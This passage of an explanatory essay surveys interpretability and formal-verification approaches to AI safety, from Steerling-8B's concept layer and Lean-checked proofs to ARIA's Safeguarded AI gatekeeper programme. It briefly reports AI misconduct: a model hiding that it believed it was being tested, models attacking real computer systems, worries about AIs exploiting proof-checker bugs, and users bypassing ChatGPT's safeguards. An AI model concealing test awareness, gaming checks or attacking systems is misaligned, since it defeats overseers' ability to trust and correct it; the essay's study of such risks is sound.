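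Suppose the concept "risk" has an activity of 0.9 and its list gives 2 when combined with the list for "dangerous". The concept then adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the score for "dangerous", which makes that word about six times as likely relative to a word whose score hasn't changed. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at a time, so a person can rank their contributions, much like the points on a credit scorecard. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed most to one passage of the answer.

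### Measuring the cost of the concept layer

Guide Labs compared small language models of two types, with and without the concept layer. It reported that the layer had a small negative effect on how performance improves with compute, and that this effect stayed constant over three orders of magnitude.

The evidence is weaker than the claim implies. The small models covered only about a 50-fold range of compute. The three orders of magnitude depend on including Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much compute as the largest small model. Guide Labs used the small models with concepts to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly close, but it does not show how well the same model would have done without the layer.

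Among models that write one word at a time, the interpretable ones also appeared to be catching up. Ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 13 percent without the concept layer and 15 percent with it. Guide Labs attributed much of this difference to the fixed size of the list of concepts, which took up about 89 percent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. This put the smallest interpretable models at an unusual disadvantage, so their rapid improvement is a poor guide to what happens in larger ones. The results are encouraging because the performance gap shows no sign of growing with scale, but they can't establish its size at 8 billion parameters.

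Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with similar-sized models from other developers, all of which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scores are percentages.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
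| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The other six models average 57.8. Steerling-8B is about 10 percent below that average and almost 16 points below OLMo 2. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average, but without the school mathematics test both would lead it by one or two points.

These differences don't measure how much the concept layer lowers scores either, because the models also had different training data and methods. Guide Labs found that it had hidden too many words from its model late in the main training run, which lowered its general knowledge score, and had included too little mathematics. Another 150 billion tokens (pieces of text) of corrective training raised the mathematics score from 14.0 to 44.4. All the rival models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable.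 Steerling-8B shows that a concept layer can work in a useful model, but nobody has yet shown that a leading model could have one without losing much capability.

### Whether the named concepts drive the output

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader of the company's announcement objected that training a model's internal values to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts didn't affect its decisions.

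In Guide Labs' design, the concepts are part of the calculation that produces each word, and their contributions add up exactly to the word's score. If the concept "Risk and Danger" adds 1.8 points, removing it at the last step would lower the score by 1.8 points. Explanations added after training usually have no such guarantee.

But exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a concept means what its name suggests. Guide Labs acknowledged that a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender, which is the same leakage problem as in the bird models. To keep the model from relying on information hidden in its scores for named concepts, Guide Labs replaced those scores with the correct labels at least half the time during the main training run. It phased this out over the last 150 billion tokens, because no correct labels are available when people use the model. The risk of leakage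 may therefore have risen towards the end of training.

It is also unclear how much the named concepts contribute to the model's predictions. Guide Labs reported that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions to a word's score, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. Training pushed the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones missed, so the figure could be high even if the named concepts contributed very little.

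The residual is another gap in the explanation. In tests on a smaller model, leaving it out reduced capability so much that Guide Labs kept it. The company reported in its release post that removing it from the finished model only slightly affected results on several tests. Both findings can be true, because the residual may matter more during training than afterwards.

A more direct test is to strengthen a concept and see whether the text changes. In Guide Labs' first attempt, strengthening a concept raised its presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a 0-to-2 scale, as judged by another language model. However, the writing became less fluent, and some rarer concepts never became active. The company then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the score rose to 1.25. The named concepts can therefore influence the output, at least after training for that purpose. But the test strengthens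 a concept in many layers at once, so it doesn't show which concepts produced an unaltered answer.

Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step. A user can see that "Risk and Danger" contributed to an answer about savings, but not how the billions of parameters before that layer linked the question to risk. Guide Labs says it does not claim to make the whole model understandable. In OpenAI's sparse models, by contrast, researchers can follow some computations from start to finish, but only in small models doing simple tasks.

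### Interpreting ordinary models after training

Most interpretability researchers study models that weren't designed to be interpretable. Their methods don't make the model less capable, and researchers can use them on the best models available, which are usually the ones that most need checking.

One common method is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's internal values. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks those values into a large set of simpler features. Guide Labs argued that neither reliably shows what the model is doing. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different sets of features.

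A newer method translates a model's internal values into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first learns to describe a set of internal values in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the values from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods.

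Anthropic used this technique before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model trained to misbehave, and those with access to the translations did better than those without. This is weaker evidence about how a model works than a complete circuit, but it comes from a commercial model and is directly relevant to whether its safety tests can be trusted.

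Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards this more practical kind of work. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them down into understandable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

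Lindsey gave several reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey thought this made it more urgent to improve and deploy methods for inspecting a model's internals directly. Claude and other AI models had also seriously misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

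Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers had assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons in openly available language models could be useful without any special training. The neurons they selected to detect harmful text generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Individual neurons also helped uncover hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. If neurons in ordinary models are already this informative, developers have less reason to pay 100 times as much for a sparse model.

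## Neurosymbolic systems

A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which remains opaque, with explicit rules, formal logic or a program that checks proofs. The network handles messy input such as photographs or ordinary language, and the symbolic part does some or all of the reasoning.

The safety claim is about the symbolic part. People can inspect explicit rules before using them, and if the rules and the facts are right, any conclusion that follows logically is right too. Testing can't give the same assurance about a neural network, because the next input may differ from all the ones people tried. But the facts usually come from the network, and if it misreads a 7 as a 1, correct arithmetic will still produce the wrong total.

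Scientific American calls the definition of neurosymbolic AI blurry, and systems with little in common share the label. One way to tell them apart is by what passes between their neural and symbolic parts.

| Design | What the network sends | What it gets back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in training | Probabilities for each reading of the input | Corrections that change the network | DeepProbLog |
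| Propose and check | A suggested step or proof | Acceptance, rejection or new deductions | AlphaGeometry |
| Tool use | A program or formal question | A result, which the model can use or ignore | A chatbot that runs Python |

The safety claim is strongest for propose-and-check systems because the symbolic part must approve an answer before the system can give it, whereas a model that uses tools can answer without them.

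### Adding handwritten digits with DeepProbLog

DeepProbLog is a programming language that builds logic into a neural network's training. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues tested it on pairs of images of handwritten digits. A network gives each image a probability of being each digit from 0 to 9, and a rule written by a programmer then adds the two digits. Each training pair is labelled only with its correct sum, so the network has to learn what each digit looks like from the sums.

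Suppose the network gives these probabilities, and the correct sum is 1:

| | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Two digits can add up to 1 in two ways, as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0. DeepProbLog multiplies the probabilities within each way and adds the results:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50

Training then adjusts the network to bring 0.50 closer to 1. A small rise in the first image's probability of being 0 raises the total by 0.6 times as much, while the same rise in its probability of being 1 raises it by only 0.2 times as much. The network therefore mainly learns to classify the first image as a 0, although nobody has labelled it.

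With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2 percent of sums right. An ordinary network, which had to learn addition as well as the digits, got 93.5 percent. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog got 67 percent and the ordinary network 24 percent, though DeepProbLog's results varied widely between runs. After a small change to the addition rule, DeepProbLog also got 93 percent of sums of two-digit numbers right without retraining its digit reader. On this task, the more inspectable system was also more capable, so its alignment tax was negative.

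### Why logic in training stayed small

Two one-digit numbers have 100 possible readings. Each extra digit per number multiplies that by 100, so two four-digit numbers have 100 million. DeepProbLog accounts for every reading that gives the right answer, and *A-NeSI* (2022) found that DeepProbLog's running time also rose about 100-fold per digit. In *DPNL* (2026), Valentin, Genevès and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on longer sums, and it ran out of time at three digits.

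Their own method avoids much of this work by ruling out whole groups of readings at once. If the correct sum is 63 and the last digits are read as 4 and 5, no choice of first digits can give 63, so the program skips them all. Even so, exact calculation took 0.03 seconds per example for two-digit numbers, 0.48 for three and 6.1 for four, and it ran out of time at eight. An approximate version averaged 72 percent accuracy on eight-digit numbers, but its results were erratic.

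Addition doesn't have to cause the explosion, since a child adding long numbers only has to remember what to carry. *Π-NeSy* (2025), which reasons with degrees of possibility instead of probabilities, handled 100-digit numbers. But a general-purpose system has to find a shortcut for each new problem, and some problems may not have one.

Hand-written rules were another limit. As with expert systems, somebody has to choose the concepts and write the program for every task. The network then learns whatever makes that program give the right answer. In one DeepProbLog experiment, the third image in each example showed the sum of the first two. The network learned to read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. Manhaeve and colleagues prevented this by penalising the network for giving the same answer too often.

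Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found a subtler version of the problem. One task was to name a plant from a photograph of a leaf, using a decision tree based on the leaf's edge, shape and texture. The researchers looked at leaves that a network trained with the tree had named correctly and a general model had not. In most of these cases, people disagreed with the trained network about the edge and the shape. The network had apparently learned to report whichever features led to the right species. Although the rules were readable and the answers were correct, the stated reasons were often false, much like the leaky concepts in the bird models.

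The general model in that comparison had no special training. Stein and colleagues asked it to describe the input and passed its description to the same hand-written program. Across five tasks, they compared the best system of this kind with the best one trained with logic:

| Task | Lead of the system trained with logic, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Naming plants from leaves | +31 |
| Handwritten arithmetic | +25 |
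| Adding five digits | +11 |
| Questions about pictures of simple objects | −15 |
| Family relationships in a story | −39 |

Training with logic still won three of the five, but its lead shrank as the general models grew. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. Slight noise in the images also hurt the specially trained systems more than the general models. Researchers continue to improve the design, but their tests remain small. *DPNL*, from October 2026, used digit sums, Sudoku grids and 110 photographs of leaves. Training with logic remained a research niche and never became a common way to build products.

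### Silver medals with formal languages, gold in prose

Mathematics suits propose-and-check systems because a program can check a formal proof completely. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic engine that applies the rules of geometry. The engine deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model can add the midpoint of the third side. This divides the triangle into two smaller ones with matching sides, from which the engine can deduce that the angles are equal.

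AlphaGeometry, which combines a neural network with a symbolic engine, solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a contest for school students. Later tests suggest that the engine deserved more of the credit, much of which went to the network. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the same problems with older symbolic methods and without a neural network. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a symbolic engine solved 25 when it added points at random, and 28 when it chose them using hand-written guidelines.

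AlphaGeometry 2 solved 84 percent of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from its predecessor's 54 percent, according to Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They credited improvements to the language model, engine and search.

For other kinds of problem, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement, attempting huge numbers of formal problems, and each proof that Lean accepted reinforced the steps that had produced it. Lean's check is a much more reliable reward than a person's opinion, because it rejects proofs that are persuasive but wrong.

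Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an unreleased OpenAI model each solved five of that year's six problems, a gold-medal score. Both were general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. Formal languages no longer gave AI an advantage on school-level problems, and human graders could check proofs of a few pages.

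### The Lean-checked proofs of 2026

Human graders could not have kept up with the proofs that followed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that the company had fully formalized its results in Lean. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean.

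Reading the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at one line per second would take more than six months without a break, but the Lean community certified it in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked the proof. One of those programs took under half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

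In these systems, tool use and propose-and-check overlap. A general model can write Lean, run the checker and revise its work repeatedly, using the checker like any other tool. But mathematicians can also run the checker and refuse to rely on the proof until it passes, so they don't have to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

### What a checked proof guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the checking software works. The formal statement may still differ from what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. The attempt looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.

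That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the result. An error that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because no such number exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The Riemann hypothesis was well protected against such errors. Its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have shaped the statement to fit Alpöge's proof. Experts had vetted it, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

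Other theorems are harder to vet. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. Among 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw Lean files beside a paper could easily have assumed so.

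A proof can also rely on an extra axiom that assumes its conclusion. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones in the Riemann proof.

The remaining risk is a bug in the checker. For years people found very few serious ones, but *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try unless asked. In response, Breitner supervised Claude in building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), therefore recommends a second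 version in another programming language, because the same bug is very unlikely to affect both.

Lean's older official checker had verified con-leche's proof, and checkers by several other people also accepted the Riemann proof, so confidence in these AI-written proofs does not depend solely on an AI-written checker. By this point the formal statement is far more likely to be wrong than the proof.

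A checked proof need not be understandable. A person could follow one of MYCIN's consultations rule by rule, but nobody can follow 17 million lines, and the Lean communities looked forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas. Symbolic AI originally appealed to people because they could both read its reasoning and rely on it. The proofs of 2026 were still reliable, but they were largely too hard for people to follow.

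Formal proofs also became much easier to write. The engineers who proved the seL4 operating-system kernel correct spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the software. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, wrote that this sort of effort had kept formal verification extremely niche, and expected language models to take over much of it. It matters little if a model's proof is ugly, because the proof only has to be valid.

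### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Many businesses want a chatbot that doesn't misstate their rules. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, sells a product for this called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model turns a company's written policy into formal rules, which the company should review. When a chatbot answers a customer, a language model translates the exchange into the same formal terms, and a solver checks whether the answer agrees with the rules.

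Suppose a policy grants parental leave to full-time staff after 12 months. An employee says they have worked full-time for eight months, and the chatbot tells them they qualify. The solver finds that "full-time", "8 months" and "qualifies" cannot all be true under the policy, and reports the conflict. If the employee had written "since around last summer", the number of months given to the solver would have been a guess, and a wrong guess could have led to a wrong result even though the solver's reasoning was valid.

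AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting false answers. AWS repeated the figure in a June 2026 announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a proof should not be wrong 1 percent of the time. Most of the errors probably come from translating between language and logic, which the solver cannot check. The figure is Amazon's own, and "up to" makes it a best case, so a company with vaguer policies or less careful customers should expect lower accuracy.

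The product has other limits. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists support for US English only. The checks report a bad answer but don't block it, so the company's own software has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer to clarify. A company can turn this into a strict propose-and-check system by refusing to send anything that fails, but it will then hold back some correct answers too. AWS tells financial firms that automated reasoning needs precisely defined rules and can't handle ambiguous situations or subjective decisions. It suits questions about eligibility for leave, but not judgments about whether a reply to a grieving customer is kind.

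### Whether tool use vindicates the neurosymbolic approach

Gary Marcus and Douglas Lenat proposed joining language models to a system like Cyc. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need symbols, and in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* he wrote that the leaders of machine learning had tried to suppress this idea and then proved it right by accident. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could write and run Python programs. Marcus considers these models neurosymbolic because Python is a symbolic system with exact rules.

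The tests by Stein and colleagues support the technical part of the argument. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash how two people in a story were related, its accuracy fell as the chain of relationships grew longer. Accuracy stayed high when Gemini only extracted the stated relationships and a program worked out the rest.

In the online discussion *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter thought Marcus had conceded the argument. If giving a model Python counts as a victory for symbols, the commenter wrote, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another replied that Marcus was complaining about leaders who had denied any need for symbols, which is a fair point about the history. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that the whole argument was a distraction: "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

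One way to judge whether the learned or the symbolic part matters more is to compare cases where one changed and the other stayed much the same. In Olympiad geometry, random suggestions did about as well as AlphaGeometry's trained network, so most of the system's performance came from the symbolic engine. In the rest of mathematics, the evidence favours learning. AlphaProof already had Lean when it needed days to solve school problems, and the general models that won gold in 2025 didn't use Lean. The main change between 2024 and 2026 was in the models, and the proof checker contributed most by letting people trust the results.

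Tool use also leaves out the inspectable store of knowledge that Marcus and Lenat wanted from a system like Cyc. A language model keeps its knowledge in its weights and writes a new program for each question, so the only lasting symbolic part is the interpreter that runs these programs. Marcus has since conceded in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the approach is a starting point and "not a panacea", and that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code still can't be trusted.

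Developers kept solvers, proof checkers and code interpreters by building them into the dominant systems. These tools' guarantees cover only the question the model passes to them. In an example from Stein and colleagues, ChatGPT answered a question about a picture by writing an incorrect program, which the interpreter ran exactly as written.

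## Programmes for AI with mathematical safety guarantees

A proof checker can only guarantee answers to questions stated formally. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending such guarantees to what AI systems do in the physical world, such as driving a car or running a power grid. The 17 authors included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

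A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what people are unsure about. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails. The AI can remain a black box because only its behaviour has to meet the specification.

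Dalrymple and colleagues ranked versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | An opaque simulator learned from data | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few safety properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
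| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A proven limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

### Balancing a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) considered balancing the electricity grid as one application for a British research programme. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and keeping Britain's grid in balance cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).

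Suppose an AI controller decides every half hour how much gas-fired capacity to keep ready on a small grid. In the world model, demand will be between 980 and 1,020 megawatts (MW), and wind farms will supply 280 to 320 MW. A battery can add 30 MW. The specification is that supply must always be able to meet demand.

1. The controller proposes 690 MW of gas. With the battery, that makes 720.
2. The verifier looks for the worst case the model allows, which is high demand with little wind. The gap is 1,020 − 280 = 740 MW, so it rejects the plan and returns this case as a counterexample.
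3. The controller proposes 710 MW of gas. The total is now 740, and the verifier approves the plan.
4. A monitor compares the model with what happens. If wind drops to 250 MW, the guarantee no longer applies, and a backup controller takes over. It might simply run every gas plant available, which is expensive but safe in more situations.

The extra 20 MW is a small alignment tax. An unverified controller could assume that high demand and low wind won't coincide, and the assumption would usually hold. The tax also depends on how good a model people can audit. If the experts trusted only a cruder forecast, with wind anywhere between 200 and 400 MW, the grid would need 820 MW ready instead of 740. A specification that tolerated a very small probability of shortage would lower the tax.

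The verifier can certify the whole controller in advance instead of checking every action. One method uses a barrier certificate, a function *B* of the grid's state. *B* must be zero or less in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and it must never increase while the controller runs the grid. If all three conditions hold, the grid can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. An untrusted AI can search for a suitable function, since one is much easier to check than to find.

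None of this helps if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for that case. If the chance of an error in the model is at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

With *ε* at 1 in 10,000 and a decision every half hour, the guarantee is 99.5 percent for a day but only 17 percent for a year. The true figure could be much higher because a wrong prediction doesn't always cause harm. But even a very accurate model gives a weak guarantee over a long period, which is one reason the researchers suggested approving systems for a limited time and then verifying them again.

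### Where the capability cost was expected

Dalrymple hoped for no loss of capability on a single task such as grid balancing. The plan was to train a controller that outperformed existing, uncertified ones and coped better with emergencies. The large loss would come from restricting the most powerful AI to verified systems, which would mean giving up most of its other uses for years.

Dalrymple estimated this cost with a simple model of two rivals, each choosing between mainstream AI and the guaranteed kind. Let *α*₀ be the share of mainstream AI's economic value that guaranteed systems can deliver during the first *T* years, after which the restriction ends. If *γ* is the yearly discount factor, the share of total value kept is

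*γ*ᵀ + *α*₀(1 − *γ*ᵀ)

In the successful scenario, *T* is 10 years, *α*₀ is 16.9 percent and the discount rate is 5.33 percent, which gives about 66 percent. Both sides would therefore give up 83 percent of AI's value for a decade. Dalrymple thought they could rationally agree to this if the wait was under 15 years, guaranteed systems delivered more than 5 percent of the value, and the alternative carried a high enough risk of disaster. The numbers are assumptions, but they show how much the plan relied on international agreement. Jan Leike had doubted that a company in a competitive market could bear even a 10 percent tax.

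Dalrymple and colleagues expected the cost per system to fall over time because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods. That is plausible for the verifier, but world models need more upkeep, as XCON's rules did. A model of an electricity grid, for instance, goes out of date when enough households install solar panels.

### The £59 million programme and the cancelled machine learning

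The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed £59 million over four years to Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI. The programme's central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI-built system that would let another AI act only within verified limits. Each of its three technical areas was meant to refute a sceptical claim.

| Technical area in 2024 | Claim to refute | What happened |
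|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding: languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded and renamed "Tooling" |
| Machine learning: AI that builds models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | Such AI would not be economically competitive | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications: use in real organisations | Everyone would choose mainstream AI anyway | Redirected to cybersecurity in 2026 |

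ARIA planned to give the machine-learning area £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, as a single award to a non-profit organisation. It had already invited teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues shortly before the deadline that he would probably select none of the teams. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed.

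Dalrymple's reason was that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, a trend he also saw in measurements by the evaluator METR. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that general-purpose models would use.

Events have supported part of this forecast. By late 2026 general models were writing very large proofs in Lean, so paying a separate team to develop proof-writing AI would probably have been a waste. There is less evidence for the other skills ARIA had wanted, such as building a trustworthy model of a grid or training a controller that a verifier can certify.

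The theory work also narrowed. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog Azimuth, reported that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project and could now work on whatever they liked. The remaining teams were to focus on core software, one general theory of building systems from smaller parts, and example applications.

### The 2026 thesis and the turn to cybersecurity

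By May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, had replaced Dalrymple as director, and he had become its technical adviser. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, gave a second reason for changing course, which was that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

ARIA's main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can restrict only the AI that people choose to run behind it, so once powerful models are openly available, an attacker can use one without a gatekeeper. ARIA therefore cancelled its next funding round for physical systems such as grids, though they remain a possible later application.

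The first priority became software that can withstand attacks by AI. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power stations, water systems and air traffic control. A precedent was HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, which had put verified components such as the seL4 kernel into vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive.

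Ammann expects AI to make proofs on that scale take much less work. Software is also easier to prove things about than a grid, because its designers can know exactly how each part should behave.

Results are still scarce. According to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break it. As of December 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first cybersecurity call. One of the original application teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and had built mathematical models of the process, but it was still working with companies to build and test products. The original goal was a verified AI controller in everyday use, and ARIA has not reported one.

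### Can anyone write an adequate world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson also argued that, even with such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to prove much about what an AI would do in it.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already know the laws governing everyday events. Another participant answered that nobody can work out how water freezes from those laws alone, so scientists also rely on measurements. Omohundro's stronger reply was that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. That works for a firewall and perhaps for a power grid, but not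 for the human body or the economy, which nobody designed.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty, as the wind forecast does. An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

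The second answer is insufficient because the gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit, and an AI's predictions could be accurate but depend on billions of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggested listing a range of things people might do and requiring safety in every case. But people might do almost anything, and if the range is wide enough to be realistic, the verifier may reject every useful plan.

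The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, thought that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather they spent that time studying the threats directly. The speaker also argued that even a small language model has far too many weights for today's verification tools. Checking the AI's outputs avoids this second problem, and so does replacing the network with ordinary code. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described what he called a toy example of such a replacement, which involved extracting the method a small network had learned for adding numbers, turning it into a program and proving the program correct.

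### Can anyone specify harm?

Specifications become harder to write as the AI's job becomes less clearly defined. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could specify something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm.

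A commenter on Dickson's post showed that the problem exists even in software. Developers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

How hard it is to prove a DNA synthesis machine safe depends on how the safety requirement is worded. A machine that provably refuses to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens has a clear specification. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless to people is a harder task, and the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* jokes that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

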